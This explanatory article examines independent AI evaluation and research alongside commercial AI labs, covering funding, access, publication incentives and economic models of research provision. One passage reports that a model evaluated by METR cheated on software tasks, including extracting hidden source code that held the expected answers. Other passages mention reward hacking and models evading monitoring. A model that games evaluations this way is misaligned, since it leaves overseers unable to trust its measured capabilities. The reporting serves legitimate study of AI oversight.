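# Independent AI research and commercial AI development: support, competition, access and funding

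## Who studies AI outside the companies, and what independence means

Independent AI research is the study of artificial intelligence by people who do not work for the companies that build it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. Their own researchers improve the models and test them for faults and dangers. Outside researchers at universities, non-profit groups, testing firms and government institutes study the same models, sometimes with a company's help and sometimes with only a customer's account. People in the field disagree about whether this outside work strengthens the companies' own research, duplicates it or depends on it too heavily to count as independent.

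A test from June 2026 shows most of the difficulty in defining independence. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (the copy of the model saved at the end of training), a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails, and access to the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. METR also discloses that OpenAI is one of the companies that have given it free tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for use of their models.

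METR gave Sol a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40), 71 hours if the cheating attempts were excluded (13 to 11,400), and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR trusted none of these figures. Without a reliable estimate of its own, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art.

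METR disclosed an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would look only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusion at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Neither side seems to have behaved badly, though anyone who relies on the result is relying on METR's word that OpenAI did not use that right.

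### The outsiders

University researchers are the most familiar kind of outside researcher. Their employer pays them regardless of what they find and customarily lets them publish it. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluation methods, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Jacob Steinhardt is an assistant professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he is also the founder and chief executive of Transluce, which belongs to the next group.

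Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that builds open-source tools that use AI systems to examine other AI systems. Its founders said they set it up outside the industry because companies' commercial priorities conflict with judging the safety of their own models, so companies cannot be the main judges of it. METR, the best-known non-profit in this line of work, began as ARC Evals, Beth Barnes's project within the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. Barnes had left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher there. She told TIME that she wanted a neutral third party to develop tests of AI models, and that as one of OpenAI's more openly critical employees she expected to be more effective from outside. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave the Alignment Research Center and, according to METR's *Updates*, became a standalone non-profit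 under its new name on 4 December of that year.

Other testers are ordinary companies with investors. Vals AI writes benchmarks with lawyers, accountants and finance professionals, and keeps the test questions private so that they cannot leak into AI companies' training data. It raised $40 million in August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it. The venture investor a16z, which led the round, holds that every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper. Another investor, 8VC, stresses in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* that Vals has no model of its own to sell. This is a real advantage over a company that grades its own models, though both descriptions come from firms that own part of Vals. 8VC adds that AI companies use Vals to see how their models compare. If they pay for that service, Vals earns money from the companies it ranks.

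LMArena, which helps developers measure the quality of their models' output, shows how much the categories overlap. Two Berkeley researchers founded it in 2023, and by January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) names the University of California's investment arm as one of the two lead investors in the latest funding round. A public university system therefore has a financial interest in a company that evaluates commercial AI.

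Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a project without charitable status. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Its managers argued that a non-profit could not meet the growing demand for safety research and testing at scale. Venture investors provided seed funding, and a separate product team now builds tools to monitor AI coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision. Apollo wants its first customers to be companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", a description that fits the AI companies whose models it evaluates. As a safeguard, it reserved one board seat, and a second once the board grows, for directors who are independent of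 the company and its funders and whose mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

The fourth group works inside government. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before release. The United States set up a similar body, the AI Safety Institute, in its National Institute of Standards and Technology and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Public bodies also pay for outside work. METR lists the British institute among its funders and has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

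Andrew Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations globally. He runs Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for licensed AI verifiers.

### Four kinds of independence

An organization's legal form does not fully settle whether it is independent, because independence has several parts and an organization can have some without the others. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues from academia, non-profits and companies ask that auditors of AI companies be free from commercial or political influence. To guard against different kinds of pressure, they propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction.

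Financial independence concerns who funds the researcher. METR is funded mainly by donations, refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies and takes no payment for its risk assessments. But AI companies give it free tokens, which it would otherwise have to buy with donated money. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free use of companies' products and work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

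Access independence is the ability to study a model or a company without the company's consent. Researchers who need only a public product largely have it. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments use only public products, and that it is rarely possible to tell from the public record whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Researchers who need more access must negotiate with the company. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days with a pre-release version of the Astra model but received four. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its test. For Sol, METR could not check whether OpenAI's models were learning to evade the company's monitoring, because that would have required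 deep access to internal systems.

Editorial independence is control over what appears in print. The Sol evaluation needed OpenAI's approval. A month earlier, METR had secured better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), under which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public text. The four companies could still remove non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any of them could also have withdrawn without announcement before approving the use of its information. A contractual right to publish protects researchers from a veto but does little to reduce their wish to be invited back. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the process and some smaller judgements. It sometimes left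 out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Many careful editors would cut such claims anyway, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether METR was being careful or deferring to the companies.

Careers and friendships can also affect researchers' independence. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such overlap comes with expertise, since people who know the subject will have crossed paths. He has a point, and Barnes's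 career suggests that a past job need not produce loyalty to the old employer. Future jobs may matter more. Researchers who hope to work at an AI company have a reason to avoid offending it, and a list of their past employers won't show this.

The UK institute shows most clearly that an organisation can have one kind of independence and lack another. Taxpayers fund it, so no AI company can cut its budget. But it reports that it sees unreleased models early through close collaboration with the companies, so it depends on them for access. Public funding also does not make it independent of government. A minister told the UK Parliament that the institute concentrates on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and that its work does not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which the department handles elsewhere. Someone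 worried about discrimination by AI systems would therefore have to look to other researchers.

### Complement, substitute and dependence

In economics, two kinds of research are complements if more of one raises the value of doing a little more of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. If V(c, o) is the total benefit from an amount c of company research and an amount o of outside research, the two are complements where ∂²V/∂c∂o is positive and substitutes where it is negative.

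If an outside laboratory invents a tool that finds a model's faults twice as fast, each hour a company spends on testing yields more, and the two efforts are complements. Transluce claimed a result of this kind in an appeal to donors, reporting that developers had used its systems to align Claude 4, an Anthropic model. If outsiders instead run the same tests by the same method as the company, the company's next run will reveal little new, and its managers may decide to do less testing. The outsiders' run could still have some value as a check if readers doubt the company's honesty. An outside test can therefore substitute for a company's own test as a source of technical knowledge while still complementing it by adding trust.

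One side depends on the other when it cannot do its work without something the other is free to withhold. Complementarity is always mutual, because if more of one activity makes additional work on the other more valuable, the reverse is also true. Dependence can run in only one direction. METR could not have tested Sol before release without OpenAI, but OpenAI could have released Sol without METR. Two bodies of work can be complements even when one depends on the other, and the Sol evaluation looks like such a case.

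Optimists argue that independent research makes commercial work more valuable. Brundage and colleagues expect that credible outside scrutiny would let customers and investors commit to AI with more confidence, above all in high-stakes uses. That benefit depends on customers believing the outsiders, so optimists have as much reason as anyone to care about independence. A second view is that outsiders should do the research companies would underfund. Some research is a public good, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it, and even a well-run, well-intentioned company will fund too little of it. METR describes independent funding as crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research. But AI companies do pay for a good deal of safety research, so defenders of this view have to show which work would go undone.

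Sceptics argue that outside research depends on terms set by the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project and holds the reserved seat on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate conditions to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. If he is right, evaluators that publish critical findings should lose access, but METR kept its access to Anthropic after doing so. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey the company relied on offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. By November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report and assessed how far AI was speeding up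 research inside the company. One company's tolerance over six months is weak evidence against the sceptics, because a company can stop inviting an evaluator and the public may see little sign of it. The agreements behind METR's four-company report expressly allowed withdrawal without public notice.

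## Research that companies have little reason to do or to publish

The idea that outsiders should do the research companies neglect rests on an argument Richard Nelson made in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A study is worth doing if its benefits to everyone exceed its cost, but a profit-seeking firm counts only the benefits it can keep, and rivals who read the result can use it without paying for it. Nelson expected firms to underinvest most in basic research, where nobody can predict which products a discovery will serve. He expected the problem to be smaller in firms with so many lines of business that almost any discovery will be useful somewhere.

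Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why firms cannot easily sell knowledge. Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and then they have no need to pay for it. Arrow also pointed out that letting one more person read an existing study costs almost nothing, so the best price for readers is zero, but at that price no firm has a reason to produce the study.

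Nelson's argument that companies underinvest in research when others get most of the benefit applies only partly to AI companies. If one of them found that a common training method makes models flatter their users, every other developer could use the finding, as could regulators and teachers, and the company that paid for the research would collect a small fraction of the benefit. But the leading AI companies are few and very large, and they sell to almost every industry, so they resemble the firms that Nelson expected to do the most basic research. A model that follows instructions reliably is also easier to sell. The theory therefore gives reason to expect companies to neglect safety research mainly where the benefits go to people who are not customers, or where the findings would hurt sales.

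Other funders have to support the research that companies neglect. Burton Weisbrod argued in the 1970s that elected governments supply public goods roughly to the level the typical voter wants, and that people who want more, or want something unusual, fund non-profits. Henry Hansmann gave a different reason for non-profits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Buyers who cannot tell whether they got what they paid for prefer an organisation that cannot pay out profits to owners, because its managers gain less by cutting corners. Both accounts fit AI research fairly well. METR's donors presumably worry about dangerous AI more than most voters do, and a donor who cannot check an evaluation has Hansmann's reason to prefer a charity to a consultancy. But Weisbrod's non-profits supply what their donors want, so if donors and companies are interested in the same questions, both will neglect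 the rest.

### Doing a study and publishing it

A company can have reason to do a piece of research but not to publish it. Suppose a study of how a chatbot affects its heaviest users would cost a company $2 million and be worth $2.5 million to it, because the product team would learn which features to change. The company does the study. Publishing the results would bring in another $0.3 million through easier hiring and a better reputation, but it would cost $0.6 million, because rivals would learn from the study and lawyers suing the company could cite it. The company therefore doesn't publish, although other developers, doctors, regulators and parents would have gained $10 million from reading the study.

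A loss of $0.3 million to the company has cost everyone else $10 million, and any payment to the company above $0.3 million would have avoided it. The case can be written in symbols. Let B be the value of the results inside the firm, C the cost of the study, R the rewards of publishing and K the costs of publishing. The company publishes if R > K, and it does the study if

B − C + max(0, R − K) > 0.

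The last term means that rewards for publishing can lead a company to do research as well as to release it. If a study costs $2 million and is worth only $1.8 million inside the firm, the company would do it only if publishing brought a net gain of more than $0.2 million.

A law that forced companies to publish everything could make some research public and prevent other research from happening. The condition for doing a study would become B − C + R − K > 0. In the invented case the company would still gain $0.2 million, so it would do the study and the public could read it. If the results were worth $2.2 million inside the firm, however, the company would lose $0.1 million under the law and would drop a study that it would otherwise have done in private.

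Unpublished results can still harm a company, because courts and legislators can demand internal documents. If that risk cost the company in the example $0.7 million, it would not do the study at all. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at Meta. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents and alleged that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to avoid trouble with regulators by not gathering sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. They also alleged that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

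Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a digital product collects much of the data on how it affects people in the ordinary course of business, whereas a car maker or a drug company must set out to gather it. Looking for harms therefore costs technology companies little, and they should discover them more often than most firms do. The public should then lose more from companies withholding findings than from companies not doing the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to ExxonMobil, which produced accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s and did not disclose them. They think the leaks from technology companies are a sign that much more research has been suppressed. That may be right, but leaks cannot establish it, because documents reach the press when they are striking. Their examples also come mostly from social media companies, which have had longer than the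 makers of chatbots to accumulate embarrassing findings.

### Stricter review at three companies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. The embargo covered "strategic" work on generative AI, which produces text and images. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. The transformer is the design behind today's language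 models. Google researchers published it in 2017, which greatly helped OpenAI and other rivals, who built their products on it.

Rivalry does not explain everything in the report. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the researchers' claim that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse than others. As in the invented case, publishing could have harmed the company's reputation. The researchers also said that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain, since a company would seem to gain from a rival's embarrassment. Perhaps a company that publishes its competitors' flaws can expect them to do the same. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. The many articles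 about these rules all rely on one newspaper investigation with anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm it.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that builds AI for scientific research, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules. Her company is the kind of outsider that loses in the invented case. AlphaFold is a somewhat weak example, though, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI that Google sells, and publishing a protein model reveals much less to competitors.

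If researchers value the freedom to publish, DeepMind's stricter publication rules should have made it harder to keep staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki's researchers suggest that the stricter rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. Staff who spoke to Nolan named other causes, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that could rise sharply in value when those companies go public.

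A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months went to Anthropic, which publishes far fewer papers, and another 14% went to OpenAI. Neither is an obvious choice for someone who cares mainly about publishing. A former engineer told Nolan that colleagues who arrived before 2023 thought they had joined a research laboratory and then found themselves building products. Freedom to publish was probably part of that older way of working, and its effect on departures is hard to separate from the rest.

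Meta tightened its rules too. Huang and Weinberg, in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, reported that its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) would have to submit its work to an additional review before publication. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says that LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down that September. The reported reasons included both the additional review and Meta's choice of another researcher as chief scientist of its new laboratory.

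The dispute at OpenAI concerned research on AI's economic effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's economic research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team felt a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on reporting by WIRED. At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous insiders said OpenAI had grown wary of publishing on drawbacks such as job losses and preferred favourable results, such as a report that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

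Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI was more than a research institution, because it puts AI into the world and people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. A forecast of mass unemployment from OpenAI, unlike one from a university economist, would also be a statement about the company's own product, with consequences for its sales and its dealings with governments. A spokesman said that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

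The spokesman's point seems true. OpenAI runs a programme that brings university economists onto the team part-time to lead their own work, and in April 2026 one of its labour economists presented research based on usage data, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026). Cunningham himself co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, his new employer. But the accusation was about which findings OpenAI releases, and a company can publish more every year while still holding back unwelcome ones. eWeek's account, however, names no particular study that OpenAI stopped. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the proposals for auditing AI companies, had a similarly mixed experience when he ran policy research at OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he wrote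 that it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him, but he also credited his teams with influential publications on the societal effects of language models and on regulation.

Contracts can restrict what people say about a company after they leave it. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some researchers at DeepMind in Britain found they had signed a clause barring them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. A Google executive told staff on 30 October 2026 that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. The company dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires but did not amend existing contracts. British law voids such terms where they would prevent a protected disclosure, for example of a danger to health and safety. A paper on a product's ordinary defects might not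 qualify, so a cautious scientist may not want to risk publishing one.

### What the published papers cover

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers to examine what companies neglect overall, which these disputes cannot show. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) produced 383 of these, and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) produced 795.

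The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex holds no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used a keyword search to flag papers that might concern safety, and an OpenAI model to confirm or reject each one and sort it into one of eight categories. For most comparisons, they split credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper.

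By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. Company papers also received far more citations, 78 each against 22. But companies concentrated on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation, mostly of models before release. Only universities still studied ethics and bias. Companies gave low priority throughout to research on policy and on the effects of products in use.

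A search of titles and abstracts found that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with any of eight areas where a deployed product could do serious harm. The table gives the number of papers, adjusted for authorship. Universities published about 2.3 generative AI papers for each company paper, so a ratio well above that means that an area makes up a smaller share of the companies' papers than of the universities'.

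| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Model documentation and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

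The bottom row is the most useful for testing the theory. Hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, annoy paying customers, and companies published about twice as much on them as universities did, relative to their total output. Misinformation mainly harms people who never bought the product, and companies published about a third as much on it as universities did. Medicine fits the theory less well, since hospitals are customers too, but some of these universities run medical schools and can reach clinicians easily. On persuasion and addiction, the ratio is close to the overall one. Companies and universities both neglected the subject, and nobody in the sample studied addiction or people's attachments to chatbots.

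Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of some research areas on commercial incentives and on concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity. They argue that this concern draws attention to the model and away from the product built around it, and that it spread from the companies to university centres. Readers who think extinction is a real possibility will consider the emphasis sensible. If the concern did spread this way, outside researchers have partly adopted the companies' priorities, and outside money will not automatically reach the neglected areas.

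The counts are rough. The search for medical papers looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper on diagnosis that used none of these words. The behavioural category includes reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal, often in ways that have nothing to do with users. The authors did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they left out system cards, the documents in which companies report many of their own safety tests. Their data also lack the citations of a famous OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which number about 13,000. The sample ends in March 2025, and the authors are inconsistent about which AI model sorted the papers.

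Publications also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind but also notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The drop at DeepMind looks like confirmation of the stricter rules, but universities don't embargo papers to protect a product, so part of the overall fall may come from the way the catalogue records papers. The most serious limit is that the table can't show why a paper is missing. A company that never studied misinformation would look the same as one that studied it thoroughly and withheld the results.

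### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers tell the public about their models and business. Researchers score each company on 100 points, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their leading models. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the thirteen companies shared little or no information about the environmental or societal impact of their models.

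The fall in the average score is a poor measure of how companies' behaviour changed. This edition was the first to revise the original indicators (Stanford, 2025), and the researchers made several of them harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, so the two averages cover different companies.

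Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI one point for its o3 and o4-mini models on the first 28 indicators, which concern data, computing power and environmental cost. OpenAI earned the point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It had also written that its data pipeline included "rigorous filtering", but the graders gave that a zero because OpenAI did not say what the filtering consisted of. Little of this is research in the ordinary sense, and a company could publish excellent papers and still score badly. But an outsider studying how training data affects a model's behaviour would get almost nothing from such answers.

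Wan suggests that the largest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. The index scores five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five finished in the middle. This roughly matches the invented case, where a company gains a little from a respectable amount of disclosure and loses more the further it goes beyond that. Stanford HAI stresses that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. If so, industry-wide incentives explain less than the simple theory predicts.

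### Is interpretability really the gap?

Companies publish a good deal of interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, although they might be expected to neglect it because it is slow, uncertain and basic in Nelson's sense. They also publish much of the best-known alignment research. In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. OpenAI points to its work on monitorability, which concerns whether people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. A statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists a research paper, a set of tests that OpenAI has released for others to use, the system card for GPT-6 Astra and numerous blog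 posts.

Companies have several reasons to do this research and publish it. A company that understands its models better can fix them faster, so the research pays for itself inside the firm. Strauss and colleagues note that alignment papers helped make both the research and the products of Anthropic and OpenAI prominent. Scientists who want a public reputation are easier to recruit if the company will publish their work. Regulation may also encourage openness. Wan finds that companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI score above the average for transparency, though companies that were already open may have been readier to sign. Publishing a method for reading a model's internal states also reveals little about how to build a better model.

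Companies become secretive again when research touches on the design of their models. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of discussing its model designs with an outside researcher. The three said they had raised concerns inside the company about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports both accounts, and the public has no way to tell which is right. It also reports that when Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, it excluded model architectures because it considered the risk of leaks too high. Outsiders may therefore have good published methods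 for interpreting models and still not know whether those methods will work on the next design.

The evidence for a gap is stronger for research on users and deployed products. The paper counts and the transparency index use unrelated methods, and both show that companies disclose little about what happens after release. Companies do publish some of this work. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, although Strauss and colleagues object that it covers people who use Anthropic's own app and leaves out businesses that build on its models. Companies are also hiring people who could do more. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists three well-known economists who left universities for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, and two philosophers who joined DeepMind. He adds that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic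 earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in such fields. This hiring suggests that companies value research on society, but it doesn't show how much they will let these scholars publish.

Company incentives may not be the main reason for the gap in research that collects data directly from people, by experiment, survey, interview or fieldwork. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them in universities, and interviewed 17. Researchers in every discipline said they would value doing more of this research than they did. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the largest obstacle (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). Fears about careers and publication scored about 1.

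Studying people who work with AI can cost far more than computational research. One interviewee abandoned a planned $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Technical researchers also saw less advantage in studying people than social scientists did, and several interviewees described supervisors who discouraged it. The sample came mostly from the attendees of one conference, and the interviewees probably already cared about such research, so their ratings may overstate the general enthusiasm for it. The interviews still show that university researchers with no product to protect can have ordinary reasons for choosing a benchmark over a study of real users.

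Whether a funder pays for access to company data or for staff and participants depends on why it thinks the answers are missing. Companies may be hiding them, and companies do hold most of the data on use. It may also be that nobody has done the studies because they are slow and expensive. Both explanations have some support. On present evidence, the second seems the safer assumption for subjects such as emotional dependence on chatbots, where researchers can recruit and observe people without any company's help.

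### When outside money replaces company money

Money for outside research can fail to increase the total amount of research. Suppose a foundation spends G dollars on outside work, and AI companies respond by cutting their own spending on the same work by a share s of that amount. The net addition is

G × (1 − s).

If the foundation spends $1 million and the companies withdraw $0.4 million in response, then s, the withdrawal as a share of the foundation's spending, is 0.4 and research spending grows by $0.6 million. If they withdraw the full $1 million, s is 1 and the foundation has saved the companies money without adding any research. Economists call this withdrawal crowding out. Companies might instead spend more if the outside work complements their own. The share would then be negative, and research spending would grow by more than the foundation spent.

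The share s should be high for work that companies would pay for anyway, such as reducing hallucinations or making models follow instructions, and low for work they would not have funded. A foundation that pays for studies of misinformation cannot crowd out much company research if companies were doing hardly any. But estimating s requires comparing what companies spend with what they would have spent without the outside funding, and outsiders see neither figure. Paper counts are a weak substitute because they leave out unpublished work. A company might also cut its budget in advance if its managers expect donors to step in.

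The formula measures spending on research but not who can read the results. In the invented case, suppose a foundation pays $2 million for outsiders to do the same study of heavy chatbot users, and the company hears of the plan and cancels its own. The share s is then 1 and total spending is unchanged, but the outsiders publish, so the rest of the world gets the $10 million benefit that the company would have kept from it. The company receives $2.5 million of useful knowledge for nothing, loses $0.6 million from the publicity and ends up $1.9 million ahead, compared with $0.5 million when it did the work itself. It would have a reason to obstruct the outsiders only if the publicity cost it more than the $2 million it saved. Complete crowding out can therefore be good for the public, though a funder might reasonably resent paying for a rich company's research.

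People who see outside research mainly as a way to fill gaps give it a useful but secondary role, in which companies choose their subjects first and outsiders take what remains. On this view, outsiders should leave a subject when a company moves into it, however good their work, because their money would now add less there. The view also assumes that outsiders know where the gaps are. When companies keep results private, a researcher who studies an apparently neglected question may be repeating work that a company has already done.

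Independent research can also add trust by checking work a company has already done, which the gap-filling view leaves out. If Cunningham's old team at OpenAI and his new colleagues at METR each estimated how many jobs AI will eliminate, and the estimates agreed, readers who remember why he left OpenAI would still have a reason to value METR's estimate.

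## What companies gain from credible outside evaluation

Readers who trust METR's estimate over OpenAI's are responding to an old problem in economics, that the seller of a product usually knows more about it than the buyer. George Akerlof worked out the consequences for second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In a simplified version of his argument, half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers therefore offer the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $4,000. Someone who would have paid $10,000 for a good car goes without one because its owner cannot prove that it is good.

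An AI company that tests its model thoroughly and builds strong safeguards can end up like the owner of the good car in Akerlof's argument. Suppose a hospital is choosing between that company's model and a careless rival's, and both companies call their models safe. The careful company has spent money on a quality that the hospital can't see. Trying a model before buying it mostly shows customers how well it writes or codes, and little about whether a determined attacker could get it to help break into a computer network. Akerlof's argument assumes that buyers care about the hidden quality, but much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people other than the buyer, so companies may have to convince regulators more than customers.

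A company's own assurance that its model is safe gives outsiders little information, because a company with an unsafe model would offer the same assurance. An outside evaluation adds information only if the evaluator would probably have reported something different about an unsafe model.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence, shows how much an evaluator's strictness matters. In an invented example, 60% of new models are safe. A strict evaluator passes 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. A lenient evaluator also passes 90% of the safe models, but it passes 60% of the unsafe ones. The chance that a model is safe, given that it has passed, is

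P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)].

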